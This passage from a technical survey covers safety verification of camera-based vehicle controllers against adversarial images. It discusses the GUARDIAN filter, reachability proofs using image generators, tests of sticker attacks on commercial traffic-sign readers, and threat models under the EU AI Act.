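Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with steering limited to 12° in either direction and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The flight simulator X-Plane 11 supplied views of the runway, reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. A network used these 128 values to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple controller steered in proportion to both. The aircraft had to stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

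Earlier analyses had shown that, without an attack, this controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from most but not all starting positions. The attacker in the test had white-box knowledge and used projected gradient descent to change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to ε = 0.021 (about 5/255). The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN when started from the same position. The calculations took about 0.03 seconds per step on a desktop processor, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

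Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the range of possible positions extended past the safe set. This was the third case of the proof, and GUARDIAN ordered the sharpest possible right turn. To check that the turn would have kept the aircraft on the runway wherever it actually was, the team drew 100,000 possible starting states from the initial range and simulated each with random disturbances, keeping each trajectory consistent with the images received. The aircraft stayed on the runway in all 100,000 simulations.

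These 100,000 trajectories show where the aircraft might have been during a single attack. Random disturbances are also milder than the worst permitted ones. The simulations are a useful check on the software, but only the theorem covers every attack within the limit.

A second test shows the benefit of recomputing the range for every observation. A simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, and an attacker could alter each distance by up to 0.05. With the landmarks in a square, the attack had a moderate effect. With a triangular layout, the same attack caused much larger errors in some places, and GUARDIAN's ranges widened there, so it intervened earlier. All the sample trajectories with GUARDIAN remained safe, while some left the permitted area under a standard filter that treated the estimate as correct.

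Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, another common way of keeping a system within limits. One assumed the same maximum error everywhere and was needlessly cautious where the measurements were good. Another adapted its caution but let the system cross the boundary. The third could no longer find a permitted command when the team doubled the attacker's limit. These filters were not designed for adversarial attacks, so the results reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the filters.

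GUARDIAN will be hard to apply to more complicated vehicles. The computer calculates V in advance on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion. The theorem also covers only systems with a single control input. The landmark test had two, but the team could split the system into two independent parts, whereas steering and braking in a real car affect each other. Larger images and networks would add computation at every step and probably make CROWN's bounds looser.

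### Proving safety before deployment

GUARDIAN examines only the images that arrive, so it does not need a formula for the camera. But a proof completed before deployment has to cover every image the system might receive in any state it might reach. This requires a model of h, the function that maps a state to an image, and researchers have tried both formulas and neural networks as that model.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use geometry, since norm balls are a poor fit for camera movements. Their method derives the images from the state:

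1. It divides the scene into objects and records which pixels belong to each.
2. A formula gives each object's movement in terms of the state. For a robot arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and also moves with the end of the first.
3. For a range of states, such as a first joint between 45° and 50°, the program computes linear bounds on every pixel of every object.
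4. It combines the objects into one image. If a black link covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel on a white background, that pixel's value lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
5. It passes these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result is a set that contains every possible next state, and the program repeats the process from there.

Earlier geometric methods applied one transformation to the whole picture, so they could not describe two links turning in different directions. Estornell and colleagues tested their method on standard simulated tasks, including a cart that balances a pole. The proof is sound if the formulas produce the actual images. They do in a simple simulation, where a program draws the picture from the state, but no one has such formulas for a street with rain, traffic and changing light.

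A learned image generator can imitate scenes that nobody can write down. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, train a network g that takes a state s and ten additional numbers z and returns an image. The numbers z stand for everything the state leaves out, such as lighting and road texture. Their proof needs the generator to come close to every real image:

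for every state s and every environment ω, there is a z with ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the permitted error of the generator, and h now also depends on the environment. If the condition holds, a verifier can consider all values of z, widen each generated image by ε and compute all the states that could follow, which include the real system's states.

No finite test can establish this condition, because it covers every state and every environment. Ma and colleagues argue that it holds given enough training data and a flexible enough network. For their simulated taxiing task, they collected 20,000 images with known states. If the data lack a rare sight, such as an animal on the runway, the generator may be unable to produce anything close to it, and the proof would not cover it. The condition also describes natural variation rather than an attacker, so including a norm-bounded attacker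 would require widening the set of images further by that attacker's limit.

The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst environment but only a share of the starting states. The team draws N starting states at random and counts the number n for which the verifier proves safety over K steps. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw, the share of all starting states that are safe for K steps is at least

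n/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The experiments used N = 2,000. At δ = 0.05 the subtracted term is 3 percentage points, so if the verifier succeeds for 1,900 starting states, the guaranteed share is 92%. Even if it succeeds for all 2,000, the guaranteed share is only 97%. Reducing the subtracted term to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million proofs. Like the averages over test images, the bound holds only if future starting states come from the same distribution.

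Ma and colleagues also train the controller so that the proofs succeed more often, much as certified training does for classifiers. This gave clearly higher guaranteed shares than three earlier training methods in simulated taxiing, simulated lane following, and lane following with a small car in a miniature city. All the images were greyscale and 8 × 16 pixels, the same size as in the GUARDIAN test.

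Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that the additional numbers z do more harm than good. These numbers have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow a wide range of values, including ones that produce images no camera would record. The generator in this paper uses only the state. Its training penalizes errors more heavily in the pixels that affect the controller, and adds a penalty if the controller responds differently to the generated image than to the real one.

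This makes the proofs much tighter. On four simulated tasks with 96 × 96 pixel images, the proven range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that used random numbers. The generated images led to nearly the same behaviour as the real ones. The trajectories differed by less than 1% of the range of the state variables on three of the tasks, and by about 4.5% on the fourth, which simulated a braking car.

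But the proofs of Geng and colleagues apply to the loop that contains the generator, and they do not bound how far the loop with the real camera can depart from it. The differences they report between the two loops are averages from 20 starting states. Ma and colleagues do state the condition under which their proof carries over to the real system, although they cannot verify that it holds. The proofs of Geng and colleagues also cover only 20 steps, which is two seconds for the braking car. For the balancing task with four state variables, they reached no verdict on 8.2% of the starting states within the time limit.

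### How commercial traffic-sign readers respond

The systems in these proofs are small enough for researchers to analyse completely. Outsiders don't know the network or the surrounding software in cars on sale, so they can only test those cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, made by four of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33% of the sign-reading cars sold there in 2023, but this assumes that each model tested is representative of all the cars its brand sells.

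They tested stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the car. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, and designed each sticker using two public detectors, hoping it would also fool the unknown one in the car. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which makes five combinations of car and sign and 30 tests in all. The team drove past every altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

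The sticker failed all three times in 28 of the 30 tests and worked all three times in the other two. Both successes involved the stop sign on the same car, one with RP₂ and the other with SIB. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar detectors in the original papers. FTE had the best record in those papers, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed all ten of its tests here.

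The low average does not show that commercial sign readers are safe. Every time it was tested, one car on sale failed to display a stop sign because of stickers designed without any knowledge of its software. Three failures are also weak evidence that an attack never works, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The team had to rebuild the attacks because the original code had not been published.

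Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars still responded to a sign after it had been removed, which changes what an attack has to achieve. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. The three cars apparently store the type and position of a sign once they detect it, and delete the entry only after passing that position.

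With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because one successful detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose an approach of length d contains m = d/(v·t) stretches, where v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch j with probability f_j, then

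P(the sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m,

P(a false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time. The usual measure, the average over frames, would give 50% for both.

To see how much this matters for published attacks, Wang and colleagues printed them, photographed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and ran the detectors they were designed for. They then applied the formula for speeds between 25 and 35 mph:

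| Hiding attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors, original paper | Successful tests on cars | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated success over a whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last two columns refer to white-box attacks. False stop signs made with SIB had an estimated success rate of 87.6% in white-box attacks and 64.2% against unfamiliar detectors. The team did not test false signs on the cars, so the claim that appearing attacks pose the greater danger to commercial systems is a prediction.

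The formula multiplies the probabilities as if each stretch were independent. But a sticker that succeeds in one stretch probably also succeeds in neighbouring stretches under the same light, and likewise for failure, as the results of three out of three and none out of three suggest. If so, the formula underestimates how often hiding attacks succeed and overestimates how often appearing attacks do.

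Memory is also at most part of why the attacks on the cars failed. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, while the one car that the stickers fooled has memory. The slow test speed may have contributed to the failures. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, a 30-metre approach contains about 13 one-second stretches at the test speed of 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A sticker that works in 80% of stretches would work throughout the approach 5% of the time at 5 mph and 61% of the time at 30 mph. By the study's formula, hiding attacks could be considerably more dangerous on a real road than on the parking roof.

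The car remembers each sign it detects until it has passed the spot. This makes a hidden sign easier to rule out, because the certificate only has to guarantee detection during one stretch of the approach, even if the certificate fails everywhere else. Memory makes a false sign harder to rule out, because the car also remembers a single false detection, so the guarantee has to hold in every stretch.

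### Justifying the threat model

Before putting such a system on the road or the runway, a manufacturer usually has to present a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Willers and colleagues hold that no threat model is suitable by default. Until standards prescribe one for a given field, the manufacturer has to choose one for each system and defend the choice.

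For cars, they consider it improbable that an attacker would change pixel values, since this would require access to the image data inside each vehicle. Stickers on signs or on the camera are a greater concern because one attacker can affect many vehicles without breaking into any of them. By the same reasoning, the attacker in the taxiing test is hard to justify, because a safety case would have to explain what keeps the changes below 0.021. If the real concern is paint on the runway, the safety case needs a different perturbation set and a new proof.

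The safety case must also support every other assumption in the proof. For GUARDIAN, these include the error bound from calibration, the limits on wind and other disturbances, and a plan for steps at which the run-time check fails. Willers and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say in general when such evidence is sufficient. Many available measures produce a score, but no analysis shows how high the score must be to call the system safe.

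European law also leaves the choice of threat model open. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as adversarial examples. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

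The article requires measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it does not require a proof or specify a norm, patch size or success rate. A provider could therefore rely on certificates, on testing with attacks, or on both. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which may eventually narrow these options.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The obligations for an aircraft taxiing system would come instead from EU aviation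 rules. The EU must take the requirements of Article 15 into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules for AI systems that serve as safety components.
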